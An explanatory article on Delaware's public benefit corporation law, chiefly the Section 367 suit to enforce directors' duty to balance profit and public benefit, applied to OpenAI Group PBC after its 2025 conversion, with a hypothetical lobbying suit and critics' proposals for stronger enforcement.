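# Delaware's benefit enforcement suit (Section 367) and OpenAI's public-benefit mission

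## The duty to balance profit and public benefit, and how OpenAI came under it

The stated mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people do. Since 28 October 2025, OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group) has run OpenAI's business. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside profit. OpenAI Group's charter names OpenAI's mission as that benefit.

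If OpenAI Group's directors neglect that mission, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue them over the duty to weigh the public benefit, under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law. Other people, including ChatGPT users, cannot bring such a suit. OpenAI and the attorneys general of Delaware and California point to another safeguard. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and the two attorneys general supervise the nonprofit. Critics doubt that this supervision goes far enough. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, filed a federal suit to undo the conversion to a for-profit business. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that a judge dismissed the suit in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

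### What directors owe, and to whom

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its owners and managers. Its charter, formally called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, is the founding document filed with the state. It sets the corporation's purpose and the rights attached to its shares. Stockholders own the shares but do not run the business. They elect the directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on the largest transactions, such as mergers. The directors manage the company or, more often, choose the executives who do.

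Because directors control other people's property, the law makes them fiduciaries, who must use their power for the good of those they act for. Delaware directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. Much of the argument about OpenAI depends on the difference between directors of an ordinary business corporation, who owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and directors of a charity, who owe them to the charity and its purpose.

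OpenAI has its headquarters in California, but both the Foundation and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a corporation, its directors and its stockholders. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to act against OpenAI, and argued among other things that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) did not address that argument. By October California had accepted Delaware law as the standard for the nonprofit directors' duties, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

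### The balancing requirement

*Public Benefit Corporations*, a subchapter of Delaware's corporation law, sets out the rules for PBCs. Under Section 361, a PBC remains subject to the general corporation law except where the subchapter imposes additional or different requirements. Under Section 362, the charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and must identify one or more specific public benefits. The section broadly defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The statute's examples include religious, artistic, scientific and technological effects, so a mission to benefit all of humanity easily fits this definition.

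Section 365(a) sets the directors' central duty, the balancing requirement. They must manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section does not rank the three, assign them weights, or set a minimum for each. The statute lists stockholders first, and OpenAI put the mission first when it recited the list to California's attorney general, but neither order has legal force.

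In the same letter, OpenAI cited free access to ChatGPT as one way it delivers on the mission. If the directors cut the free service to raise revenue, stockholders would gain, users would lose, and the mission would probably suffer. The directors must weigh all three effects before deciding, but they meet the duty to balance whether they keep the free service or cut it.

OpenAI describes the duty somewhat more strongly than the law does. According to its web page *Our structure*, a PBC must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders. Section 362 defines a PBC as a corporation "intended to produce" a public benefit, but both it and Section 365(a) require the company to be managed in a way that balances that benefit with other interests.

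Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on its promotion of the public benefit and of the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore assesses the company against objectives and standards that it chose itself. The charter or bylaws may require outside certification, more frequent statements or publication, but the statute does not. Unless they require publication, a PBC can lawfully withhold the statement from everyone except its stockholders. OpenAI has gone further by promising California that it will report publicly, at least once a year, on OpenAI Group's progress toward the mission.

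### From charity to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). The corporation, then named OpenAI, Inc., is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Its original charter, dated 8 December 2015, is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities. The charter rules out "the private gain of any person" as a purpose, irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to charitable ends and allows no capital stock.

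OpenAI's nonprofit had no stock, and therefore no stockholders. Its bylaws let only the sitting directors elect and remove directors, so an outsider who thought the board had strayed could not vote against it. State attorneys general provided oversight instead. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

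Donations did not keep up with the cost of computing. OpenAI (2024) says it raised $137 million in cash as a nonprofit but estimated around 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In March 2019 it therefore announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP (later an LLC), to raise money from investors. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

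The operating agreement, the contract that governs such a company, mattered more than the cap. Under it, the company's duties to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". (The OpenAI Charter is a public statement of principles, not a corporate charter in the legal sense.) Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, quoted the clause at length to the two attorneys general. OpenAI put the notice in a big purple box at the start of investors' paperwork, and investors signed agreements that the obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI also warned them that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research.

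The nonprofit's board could direct the for-profit company because the nonprofit wholly owned the company that managed it. In November 2023 the board used this power to remove Altman as chief executive, but it reinstated him within days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees had backed him. The episode showed that the board's legal control was real but could be hard to use against the wishes of the staff.

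On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the arrangement. A PBC with ordinary shares would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would hold some of those shares and take up charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The main reason was that investors wanted conventional stock. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion invested in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit business. OpenAI also said that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Because OpenAI wanted to loosen the 2019 duty, this statement is good evidence of how strict the duty was.

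Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* distinguished two effects of the December plan: it would have taken control away from the nonprofit and released the operating company from its duty to advance the nonprofit's purposes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also examining the plan. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. This reversed the first effect but left the second largely in place, because the operating company would still become a PBC, with ordinary stock instead of capped returns. Unless its charter provided otherwise, it would have a duty to balance profit and public benefit instead of putting the mission first.

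OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, and its chair announced it that day in a post on the company's website, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). By then, both attorneys general had agreed not to object, on conditions recorded in the California memorandum and Delaware's Statement of No Objection (together, the 2025 agreements).

At completion, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

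On those figures, the Foundation was not the largest stockholder. It controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N stock, which carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors. In other respects, the company looks much more like an ordinary business than its predecessor did. It can issue traditional equity, and Fortune (2025) expected stockholders to gain a more prominent voice in its governance. A stock market listing could add more stockholders. O'Brien reported that OpenAI disclosed a confidential filing for a listing in June 2026, by which time its valuation had reached $852 billion.

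### What changed in law

Not For Private Gain explained to the attorneys general that two things together had kept the mission first before the conversion. The operating company had a contractual duty to put the mission above profit, and the nonprofit's board, which had a duty to the same mission, had full management control of that company. An attorney general who believed that profit had displaced the mission could take legal action against the nonprofit's directors and, through them, affect decisions about the business. Investors had little basis for complaint if they believed the mission was reducing their returns, because they had agreed to accept that.

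By default, the PBC form changes both the directors' duty and who can enforce it. OpenAI Group's directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests along with the public benefit, and if they fail to do so, the right to bring the statutory suit belongs to stockholders. The attorneys general keep their authority over the Foundation, whose directors still owe their duties to the mission. But the officials' power over charities does not extend directly to OpenAI Group's board, because OpenAI Group is a business corporation. They must instead act on how the Foundation uses, or fails to use, its control over the company.

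OpenAI argued that the new form would make it more accountable to investors and other stakeholders, and that the nonprofit's control would guarantee that it stayed faithful to its mission. Not For Private Gain (2025) described the same change as a loss of accountability. Its first letter, written in April 2025 against the original plan, warned that the power to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit would go to the people with the strongest financial reasons to favor profit. Both describe the duty accurately, but they disagree about how much the nonprofit's control can offset that risk.

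A company's charter can also depart from the default, and OpenAI Group's does so on one subject. As a condition of the 2025 agreements, its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) therefore concluded that profit still ranks below the mission in safety and security decisions, but not in others. The campaigners regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to other matters where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The rule would not normally cover a decision to cut free access to ChatGPT either, so the directors would only need to balance the mission against other interests.

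## How a Section 367 suit works: who may sue, what they must prove and what they can win

Outside safety and security decisions, OpenAI Group's directors must balance the mission against other interests, and Section 367 limits who can sue them for failing to do so. Such a suit would normally go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes over the state's corporations and has no juries. The section is two sentences long, and its current wording, which dates from 2020, gives stockholders less than the original did.

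### The 2013 and 2020 texts

When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, it titled Section 367 "Derivative suits". A stockholder brings a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2013) let stockholders with at least 2% of the outstanding shares "maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing requirement. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) contained the same rule.

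In 2020 the legislature changed the provision from a permission to sue into a restriction on suing. Under the current Delaware Code, an action to enforce the requirement, whether individual, derivative or of any other type, "may not be brought unless" the plaintiffs meet the threshold.

The old text gave large stockholders a right to sue and did not mention anyone else. A small stockholder could have argued that the 2% rule applied only to derivative suits, and brought an individual claim instead. The new text rules that out, and it no longer states that anyone may sue. The right to sue now comes from Delaware's general law of fiduciary duty, and Section 367 only adds a condition. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in their practice note for lawyers, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, still treat the section as the way stockholders hold PBC directors to account, so the right itself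 is not in serious doubt.

Read literally, the restriction also covers people who are not stockholders, so an attorney general who owns no shares in OpenAI Group could not sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Neither could a director who thinks the rest of the board has ignored the mission, unless that director holds enough stock. Under Section 365(b), PBC directors also owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so nobody acquires a claim against OpenAI's directors merely because the company's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

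### How the model legislation differs

Commentators sometimes call a Section 367 suit a "benefit enforcement proceeding", but Delaware's statute does not use that term. It comes from model legislation by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct and lobbied state legislatures to adopt its draft. Alexander (2016), who chaired the committee of lawyers that recommends changes to Delaware's corporation law, writes in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* that the committee's first reaction to B Lab was "far from positive". Members thought ordinary regulation should protect society and the environment, and they worried that managers would use the extra discretion to fend off takeovers. Delaware's governor and secretary of state encouraged the committee to reconsider, and the state wrote its own version, which differs from the model in substance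 as well as terminology.

Section 305 of the model, which Prince reprints in *B Lab Statutory Model*, lets the company itself bring the proceeding. Holders of 2% of any class or series of its shares, or of 5% of a parent company, can also bring one derivatively. Delaware's 2% is a percentage of all outstanding shares, so an investor with 2% of one small series of OpenAI's preferred stock would qualify under the model but not in Delaware. The model also measures the plaintiff's holding at the time of the alleged wrong, while Delaware measures it on the day the suit begins.

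Delaware's Section 367 does not provide for suits by the owners of a parent company. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo raise the possibility that a parent's stockholders could get around the 2% rule with a "double derivative" suit, which enforces a claim belonging to a subsidiary that the parent wholly owns or majority-controls. They add that the Delaware Supreme Court's test for such suits may make this largely impractical. A double derivative suit would not help with OpenAI in any case, because the Foundation has no stockholders and Microsoft, which has many, owned only about 27% of OpenAI Group at completion.

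States that allow benefit enforcement suits have different rules on who may bring them. Massachusetts requires no minimum holding for the company's own shareholders and also lets directors sue. Under that rule, an OpenAI employee with a single share could sue.

The model also bars money damages against a benefit corporation for failing to pursue or create its public benefit, as does Massachusetts. Delaware has no such provision. The model's bar protects the company, though, and the defendants in a derivative suit are usually the directors. Delaware protects directors by other means, which apply late in a case.

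### What 2% amounts to

The value of the Foundation's 26% stake at completion implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, which would make a 2% stake worth about $10 billion. At the June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion.

The 2% threshold is based on the number of shares, not their value. OpenAI states that all its equity holders now own the same type of traditional stock, so a holder's percentage should be close by either measure. Donovan reported in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the charter authorizes about 23.4 billion shares. If the company issued all of them, 2% would be about 468 million shares.

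Stockholders may combine their holdings to reach the threshold. On the October 2025 figures, the Foundation and Microsoft each meet it alone, and employees and other investors could form a group. Twenty holders with 0.1% each would be enough, but at the June valuation each would need stock worth about $850 million.

A stock market listing would greatly reduce the stake in OpenAI needed to sue. For a company with shares on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million figure is lower for any company worth more than $100 million.

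| Value of OpenAI Group | 2% stake, if unlisted | $2 million of stock, if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $10 billion | 0.0004% |
| $852 billion (June 2026) | $17 billion | 0.00023% |
| $1 trillion (illustration) | $20 billion | 0.0002% |
| $1.25 trillion (target, December 2026) | $25 billion | 0.00016% |

If OpenAI listed its shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, the stake required to sue would fall by a factor of 10,000. Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each could together meet that requirement.

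For now the full 2% applies because OpenAI is still privately held, as Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) confirmed on 4 December. In September 2026, three months after OpenAI's confidential filing, Altman said that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the IPO had been delayed to the first half of 2027 and gave a $1.25 trillion target for a private funding round that OpenAI had not yet completed.

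### A hypothetical suit over lobbying

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill to require outside safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model. OpenAI Group's executives tell the board that the tests would delay products and cost revenue, and the board approves a lobbying campaign against the bill for that reason. Suppose also the charter's mission-only rule for safety and security does not cover lobbying. Early investors who together hold 2.5% of the shares believe the board has sacrificed the mission and want to sue.

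**Stock ownership at the time of the wrong.** The investors' claim would almost certainly be derivative. Delaware courts look at who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy, and here the harm is to the company and its stated purpose, not to the investors personally. Section 367 expressly keeps the other conditions for derivative suits, including Section 327. Section 327 requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the wrong occurred, or to have received it later by operation of law, for example through inheritance.

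Section 327 sets no minimum holding, so an investor with one share on the day of the board's vote could in principle buy enough stock afterwards to reach the threshold. But someone who first bought stock after reading about the campaign in the news could not sue over the vote. This limits how much a listing would help enforcement. People who bought their first shares in the public offering could not challenge earlier decisions, and a group that wanted to police the mission would have to buy shares before the decisions it might want to challenge.

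**Company records.** Before filing, the investors would want to know what the board had discussed. Section 220 of the corporation law lets any stockholder, however small their stake, ask to inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The stockholder needs some credible evidence of wrongdoing, and the courts have refused requests from stockholders whose only purpose was a suit they had no standing to bring. A holder well below the 2% threshold might therefore get no records.

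Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. The law now limits books and records to mostly formal documents, including the charter, board and committee minutes, materials given to directors for their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. To get anything more, such as emails, a stockholder must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The investors could probably obtain the minutes of the lobbying vote and the executives' presentation. They would have much more trouble obtaining any private messages in which the executives were franker about their motives.

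Plaintiffs could also cite the periodic statement that every PBC must send its stockholders. If that statement listed support for safety testing among the board's objectives, the board would find it awkward to explain a campaign against a testing law.

**Demand on the board.** A claim that the directors harmed the company belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. So the investors must either demand that the board bring the case or explain in detail why a demand would be futile. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe a demand as futile when the board cannot use independent and disinterested judgment in responding to it.

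A demand would probably end the matter, because the board that approved the campaign would likely refuse it, and courts generally respect a refusal by an informed and independent board. To show futility, the investors would have to establish that at least half of the directors could not judge the demand impartially. Each of those directors would need to face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, have gained a personal benefit, or depend on someone who had gained one or faced such liability; having voted for the campaign is not enough.

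Personal liability is hard to show if the company's charter has an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Section 102(b)(7) allows these clauses, and most large Delaware companies have them. In a 2021 case about Facebook's board, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a claim covered by such a clause does not make a demand futile. Many suits over the balancing requirement could therefore fail before a judge considers whether the directors met it.

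**Whether the board balanced the three interests.** If the investors got past the demand requirement, they would have to show a breach. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe two ways to plead one. A plaintiff can allege that the directors stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or pursued it so weakly that they consciously disregarded it. Or a plaintiff can accept that the directors pursued all three but allege that they made a trade-off no rational person would make.

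Section 365(b) gives the directors a strong defense, because they satisfy their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would ...". Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo read this as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts do not second-guess a decision that has any rational business purpose.

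An argument that the lobbying was irrational would almost certainly fail. The board acted for commercial reasons, but it must weigh stockholders' financial interests, among other things. It could also have believed that the bill was badly drafted, or that delays at OpenAI would help less careful rivals. A judge could disagree with these reasons and still find that a sensible person might hold them.

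The investors would do better to argue that the board ignored the mission. If the minutes and presentation covered only cost and delay, the investors could say that the directors were not informed about one of the interests they had to balance. No reported decision has settled how much attention is enough. A well-advised board could easily avoid the problem by asking for a short paper on how the bill would affect the mission, discussing it and recording the discussion. It could then approve the same campaign. In most cases, then, investors can use the suit to challenge how directors reached a decision but not whether they gave the mission much weight.

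**What the investors could win.** Damages are unlikely, partly because a derivative suit compensates the company for its own losses, so any money would go to OpenAI Group. If the lobbying campaign succeeded, the company would have avoided testing costs and sold its products sooner. The public might be worse off, but the company would have little to recover beyond what it spent on lobbying.

The law also protects directors personally. An exculpation clause cannot cover breaches of the duty of loyalty or acts in bad faith. In an ordinary corporation, directors who consciously disregard a known duty act in bad faith, so they may have to pay damages. Section 365(c) removes most of that risk for PBC directors. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for exculpation or for indemnification, which is the company's power to cover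 its directors' legal costs and liabilities.

Under the 2013 act, a company could write this protection into its charter. Since 2020 the protection has applied automatically unless the charter provides otherwise. The legislature also tightened the rule on who may sue in 2020.

The investors may still have a narrow argument. Intentional misconduct and knowing violations of law are also exceptions to exculpation, and Section 365(c) mentions neither. The investors could argue that these exceptions apply if they had unusually damaging board minutes showing that OpenAI Group's directors knew they were breaking the balancing requirement and went ahead anyway.

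Exculpation covers only money damages, so a judge could still declare that the board had breached its duty or issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo expect that a plaintiff who alleges an irrational trade-off will have to seek an injunction unless a director has a conflict. In the lobbying case, a judge might halt the campaign until the directors had properly considered the mission, but they could then vote for the campaign again. An injunction would also have to come quickly, because the legislature might vote on the bill within weeks, which would end the campaign. A judge could still issue a declaration after that, which might embarrass the board or influence its next decision but would not bring back the bill.

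### Why a conflict of interest matters

The case would look different if several directors owned large stakes in a separate start-up that the testing law would put out of business. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo explain that a Delaware director counts as interested if, for example, the director has a personal financial stake in the outcome or receives a material benefit that other stockholders do not share. These directors would lose the protection of Section 365(b) because their decision was not disinterested. They would also lose the protection of Section 365(c), and a breach of loyalty would expose them to damages despite an exculpation clause. If they made up at least half of the board, the investors would also have a good argument that a demand was futile.

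Under Section 365(c), owning shares in the PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with a fortune in OpenAI shares could vote for the lobbying campaign, expecting it to raise the share price, and still count as disinterested, because the other stockholders would gain in proportion.

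## The case that the mission has no effective enforcer

A Section 367 suit is hard to win, and few people can bring one. On 12 May 2025, a week after OpenAI promised that its nonprofit would keep control, Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the two attorneys general, argued that the promise was not enough. It called a PBC's duty to its public benefit "toothless in practice". The letter's five signers included Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who had written a guide for founders interested in forming PBCs.

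OpenAI had published few details, so the signers assessed a PBC under Delaware's default rules, with a board that the nonprofit could elect. A director chosen by the nonprofit would owe the same balancing duty as one chosen by investors. If the nonprofit's director put profit first because the duty seemed to require it, the nonprofit might dismiss that director, but a replacement would face the same facts and might have to vote the same way. The attorneys general can act only through the nonprofit, so they would have the same problem.

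### The record in court

The signers added that no reported case had enforced a PBC's mission since Delaware created the form. That was still true in June 2026, according to *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital fund Variant. Citing a 2024 review, Variant also reports that only four listed Delaware PBCs had faced stockholder suits, none over the duty to balance.

Musk's case against OpenAI, which Variant treats as the one attempt to enforce such a mission, was not a Section 367 suit. Musk sued in 2024, before OpenAI Group existed, over commitments he traced to the founding of the nonprofit. The court dismissed the case as too late, which settled nothing about Section 367.

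The lack of cases is weaker evidence of poor enforcement than it seems. Dorff could list only fourteen publicly traded PBCs in his book, and large investors in a private company can often press the directors without suing. There would also be no cases if directors took the duty seriously. Still, no judge has shown what a breach looks like, so directors have no precedent to fear.

PBC stockholders do sue when they lose money. Park found in *Will Public Benefit Companies Commit Securities Fraud?* (2025) that investors had filed federal securities class actions against three of Dorff's fourteen companies. One was Zymergen, a biotechnology company that went public in April 2021 at a value of $5.2 billion. Within four months it admitted that the market for its main product was much smaller than it had told investors. A judge let the investors' claim proceed, and Zymergen later paid $30 million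 to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Unlike plaintiffs in a Section 367 suit, these investors need no minimum holding and can recover their own losses.

### The public cannot sue

The public has no right to enforce OpenAI Group's mission. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the stockholder suit a "hollow remedy" because the harms of AI are typically diffuse, long-term and borne by people other than stockholders. If criminals used an OpenAI model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners might have ordinary legal claims for their losses, but they could not sue the directors for neglecting the mission.

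The final deal gave the public no right to sue, but the public had none before the conversion either. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that typically only directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board. In Delaware, even donors cannot. The conversion did, however, weaken the attorneys general's position.

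There is a practical case for not letting the public sue. A mission to benefit all of humanity touches almost everything OpenAI does, so if anyone could enforce it, a judge might have to review price changes and product launches. Minimum shareholding requirements deter competitors, as well as people who would sue for publicity or to extract a settlement. Musk owned a rival AI company when he sued OpenAI, and a rival with a right to enforce the mission could use it to slow OpenAI down, whatever the merits of the claim. This is a good argument for some limit on who can sue, but a legislature could also deter nuisance suits by giving the right to a public official or an expert body.

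### The stockholders who can sue mostly gain from profit

Not For Private Gain warned in an April 2025 letter that the people able to sue would favor returns, and arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a decision that favored the mission would reduce OpenAI Group's June 2026 value of $852 billion by 1%. An investor with a 2% stake who sued to force that decision and won would lose about $170 million on paper and receive no damages.

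Even extraordinary profit can be consistent with public benefit, as Jones argues in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025). For example, an investor who thought careless safety work would eventually ruin the company might sue to stop it. But that investor would be protecting returns, and would have no reason to sue over profitable neglect.

The Harvard Law Review chapter gives a further reason to doubt stockholders as enforcers. It starts from "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for how listed companies shed their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. Each small stockholder knows that their own sale will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who foresee such a bid may adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep control.

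According to the chapter, private AI companies drift toward profit because of superstakeholders, meaning employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, and the board reinstated Altman. The chapter predates OpenAI's final structure, but the new ownership fits its argument. When the restructuring was completed, Microsoft, employees and other investors held about 74% of OpenAI Group's equity. Many of the stockholders who could bring a Section 367 suit therefore belong to the groups that, by the chapter's argument, would push for profit.

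The Foundation is the main exception, because it holds 26% of the equity and its directors owe their duties to the mission. The April letter omits this possibility, although the nonprofit would have been a large stockholder even under the original plan. But the Foundation is unlikely to sue. It can replace OpenAI Group's directors more quickly than it can sue them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board in September 2026, so they would have to authorize a suit against themselves. The Foundation also has money at stake. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant, which depends on a steep rise in the share price, would encourage it to favor speed over caution.

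Law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in March 2024, when he wrote about Musk's suit, that no contract can specify in advance whom a board should hire or how it should weigh every decision. Directors must therefore keep wide discretion, and outsiders cannot easily judge their character. He concluded that AI companies must give outsiders "actionable powers and strong incentives" to enforce the mission. Section 367 lets large investors sue, but they have little incentive to do so for the mission, and it gives no power to the public, which does have an incentive.

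A stock market listing would make it far cheaper for a campaign group or pension fund to qualify to sue, but it would still have to pay for a difficult case with little prospect of damages.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a November report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have different legal structures. Lévesque argues that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of legal structure, because all three companies need huge amounts of capital and compete with one another. But the shared pattern is a reason to look for pressure from outside the boardroom. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report, Lévesque points to stockholder activism and the disclosure rules for listed companies.

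If a listed OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing and its share price fell when the truth came out, investors could sue for their losses, as Zymergen's did, and would have an incentive to. But securities law punishes misleading statements, not neglect of a mission. A company could put revenue ahead of free access to ChatGPT without misleading investors if it openly told them it would.

### The duty to balance permits almost any choice

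Judges' deference to boards usually makes it very hard for stockholders to win, Dorff told Project Liberty in *The new trend in tech*. Vague missions make a breach even harder to prove. Variant notes that the charter of Vital Farms, a listed food company, includes "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits. OpenAI's mission is weightier but not much easier to measure. The company's directors could defend free access to ChatGPT as a way to spread the benefits of AI, or defend cutting that access as a way to pay for research.

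Defenders of the form argue that this freedom allows directors to give up profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, used Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example in an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A PBC's directors could weigh the public benefit against the price. The founders of Craigslist, an ordinary corporation, lacked that protection in 2010, when the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense they had adopted against eBay, a minority stockholder, to preserve the site's culture.

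If judges reviewed every trade-off closely, profit-minded stockholders could also challenge directors who had favored the mission. OpenAI's investors have far more money to bring such cases than its critics do.

The same freedom weakens part of the May letter's argument. The signers feared that replacement directors might have to put profit first, but the directors' duty allows almost any choice, so it will seldom require that one. If the Foundation appointed directors who favored the mission, the law would protect them as much as it would protect directors who favored profit, so the result depends mainly on who chooses the board.

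The duty could also influence directors without a lawsuit. Democracy Collaborative's *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* calls it a "legally binding commitment" to serve the public good, and many directors try to follow the law even if no one is likely to sue. Kyle Westaway, a lawyer with experience of PBCs, told Project Liberty that the form is a better foundation for responsible AI than an ordinary corporation but does not guarantee it.

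Variant cites studies showing that benefit corporations often ignore their duty to report on their public benefit. Musk's AI company, xAI, was a Nevada PBC for about a year and never published the progress reports that its status required. If companies neglect a simple reporting duty when nobody enforces it, the vaguer duty to balance probably does little to restrain a board under commercial pressure.

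The final deal partly addresses this criticism, because OpenAI Group's directors must now consider only the mission on safety and security issues. But in September 2026 the campaigners complained that OpenAI had not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions the stricter rule covers.

### Stockholders can remove the public benefit

Before 2020, a Delaware PBC needed the votes of two thirds of its outstanding stock to drop its public benefit. The legislature repealed that rule, so by default the board can now propose the change and a simple majority of the voting stock can approve it. The same amendments ended the special vote to become a PBC. These changes made the form easier to adopt, but also easier to abandon when it becomes inconvenient.

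A company can restore the higher threshold in its charter, but few do. Variant cites a 2024 study by law professor Jens Dammann of all nineteen PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four of them required a larger vote to weaken their mission, although thirteen of the other fifteen required one to change other parts of their charters.

OpenAI's deal largely answers this objection, because the Foundation must consent to a change in the mission and the attorneys general must receive 21 days' notice. The remaining risk is that OpenAI will renegotiate the deal. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements.

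### What critics would change

The May letter asked for a clause in the corporate charter stating that OpenAI Group's directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter, ahead of every other interest. The signers wanted this duty enforced in one of two ways. The nonprofit could keep at least its powers under the old operating agreement, including the power to dismiss executives as well as directors, or the corporate charter could create a separate enforcement regime at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general's existing oversight.

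Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposed that the attorneys general or an independent commission of AI experts act as the enforcer. It also called for the charter to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone.

The signers obtained the mission-first duty only for safety and security. They relied on a Delaware provision that lets a charter define directors' powers as long as it does not contradict state law. If the duty were extended to every decision, an investor could challenge it in court by arguing that the balancing requirement rules out a fixed order of priority. An expert commission would also have to get around Section 367's ownership threshold, perhaps by suing under the mission-first clause itself or under a contract with the company.

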